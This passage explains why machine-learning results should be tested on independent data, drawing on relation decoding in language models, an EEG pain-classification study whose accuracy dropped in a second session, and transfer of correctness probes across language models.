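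The last step is to run the fixed analysis once on fresh facts. Vicidomini's study of relation decoding used 888 pairs per relation in another analysis, so at least 828 should remain for each of the eight relations. A decoder trained on the original sixty pairs could then be tested on more than 6,600 new ones. If the pairs were independent, an accuracy of 74 per cent would have a standard error of about half a point. But the new pairs would share the original templates and many of the same objects, so the test would only show whether the original result depended on a lucky selection of facts or lucky analysis choices.

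### When accuracy fails to carry over

Even a result from thousands of observations can disappear in new data. Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, recorded electrical brain activity from 62 people while they judged whether photographs showed pain. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, learned to classify single trials. At least six weeks later, 27 of the participants repeated the experiment, and the recordings from this second session served as the external test:

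| Task | Cross-validation | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Face or scene | 78% | 66% |
| Painful or neutral face | 67% | Not above chance |
| Painful or neutral scene | 61% | Not above chance |

Scene classification used about 7,500 trials from the first session. If those trials had been independent, 61 per cent accuracy would have been 19 standard errors above chance. The second session still provided more than 3,000 trials of the same kind, so a lack of test data probably didn't cause the failure. Its recordings were also good enough to distinguish faces from scenes, though less accurately than before.

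It isn't clear why the classification of pain failed. The photographs appeared in random order, so a general difference between the two sessions can't explain the original accuracy. The signal may have changed between sessions, or the methods may have been fitted too closely to the first data set. The test was also fairly mild, since everyone in the second session had taken part in the first.

Tests on independent data are rare in some fields. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review of diagnostic classifiers, found that about 95 per cent of studies validated their models only on the original data set, and about 4 per cent used an independent group of patients.

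Kazei ran a comparable test on language models, taking the probes that predict correct answers and applying them to other question sets without retraining. Within a single question set, all three models had seemed to carry some information about correctness. On the other sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81 per cent of its lead over always giving the more common label, but the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs.

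For relation decoding, an external test could change one thing at a time:

| New test material | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|
| Other facts with the same templates | The original facts or choices were lucky |
| The same relations in other templates | The decoder relied on wording |
| The same relations from another source of facts | The decoder relied on peculiarities of CounterFact |

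To test whether a decoder trained on CounterFact edits has learned something general about a relation, Youssef and colleagues would have to apply it, without retraining, to Yago edits that express the same relation. Their Yago experiment did not test this, because it used different relations and they trained a new decoder.
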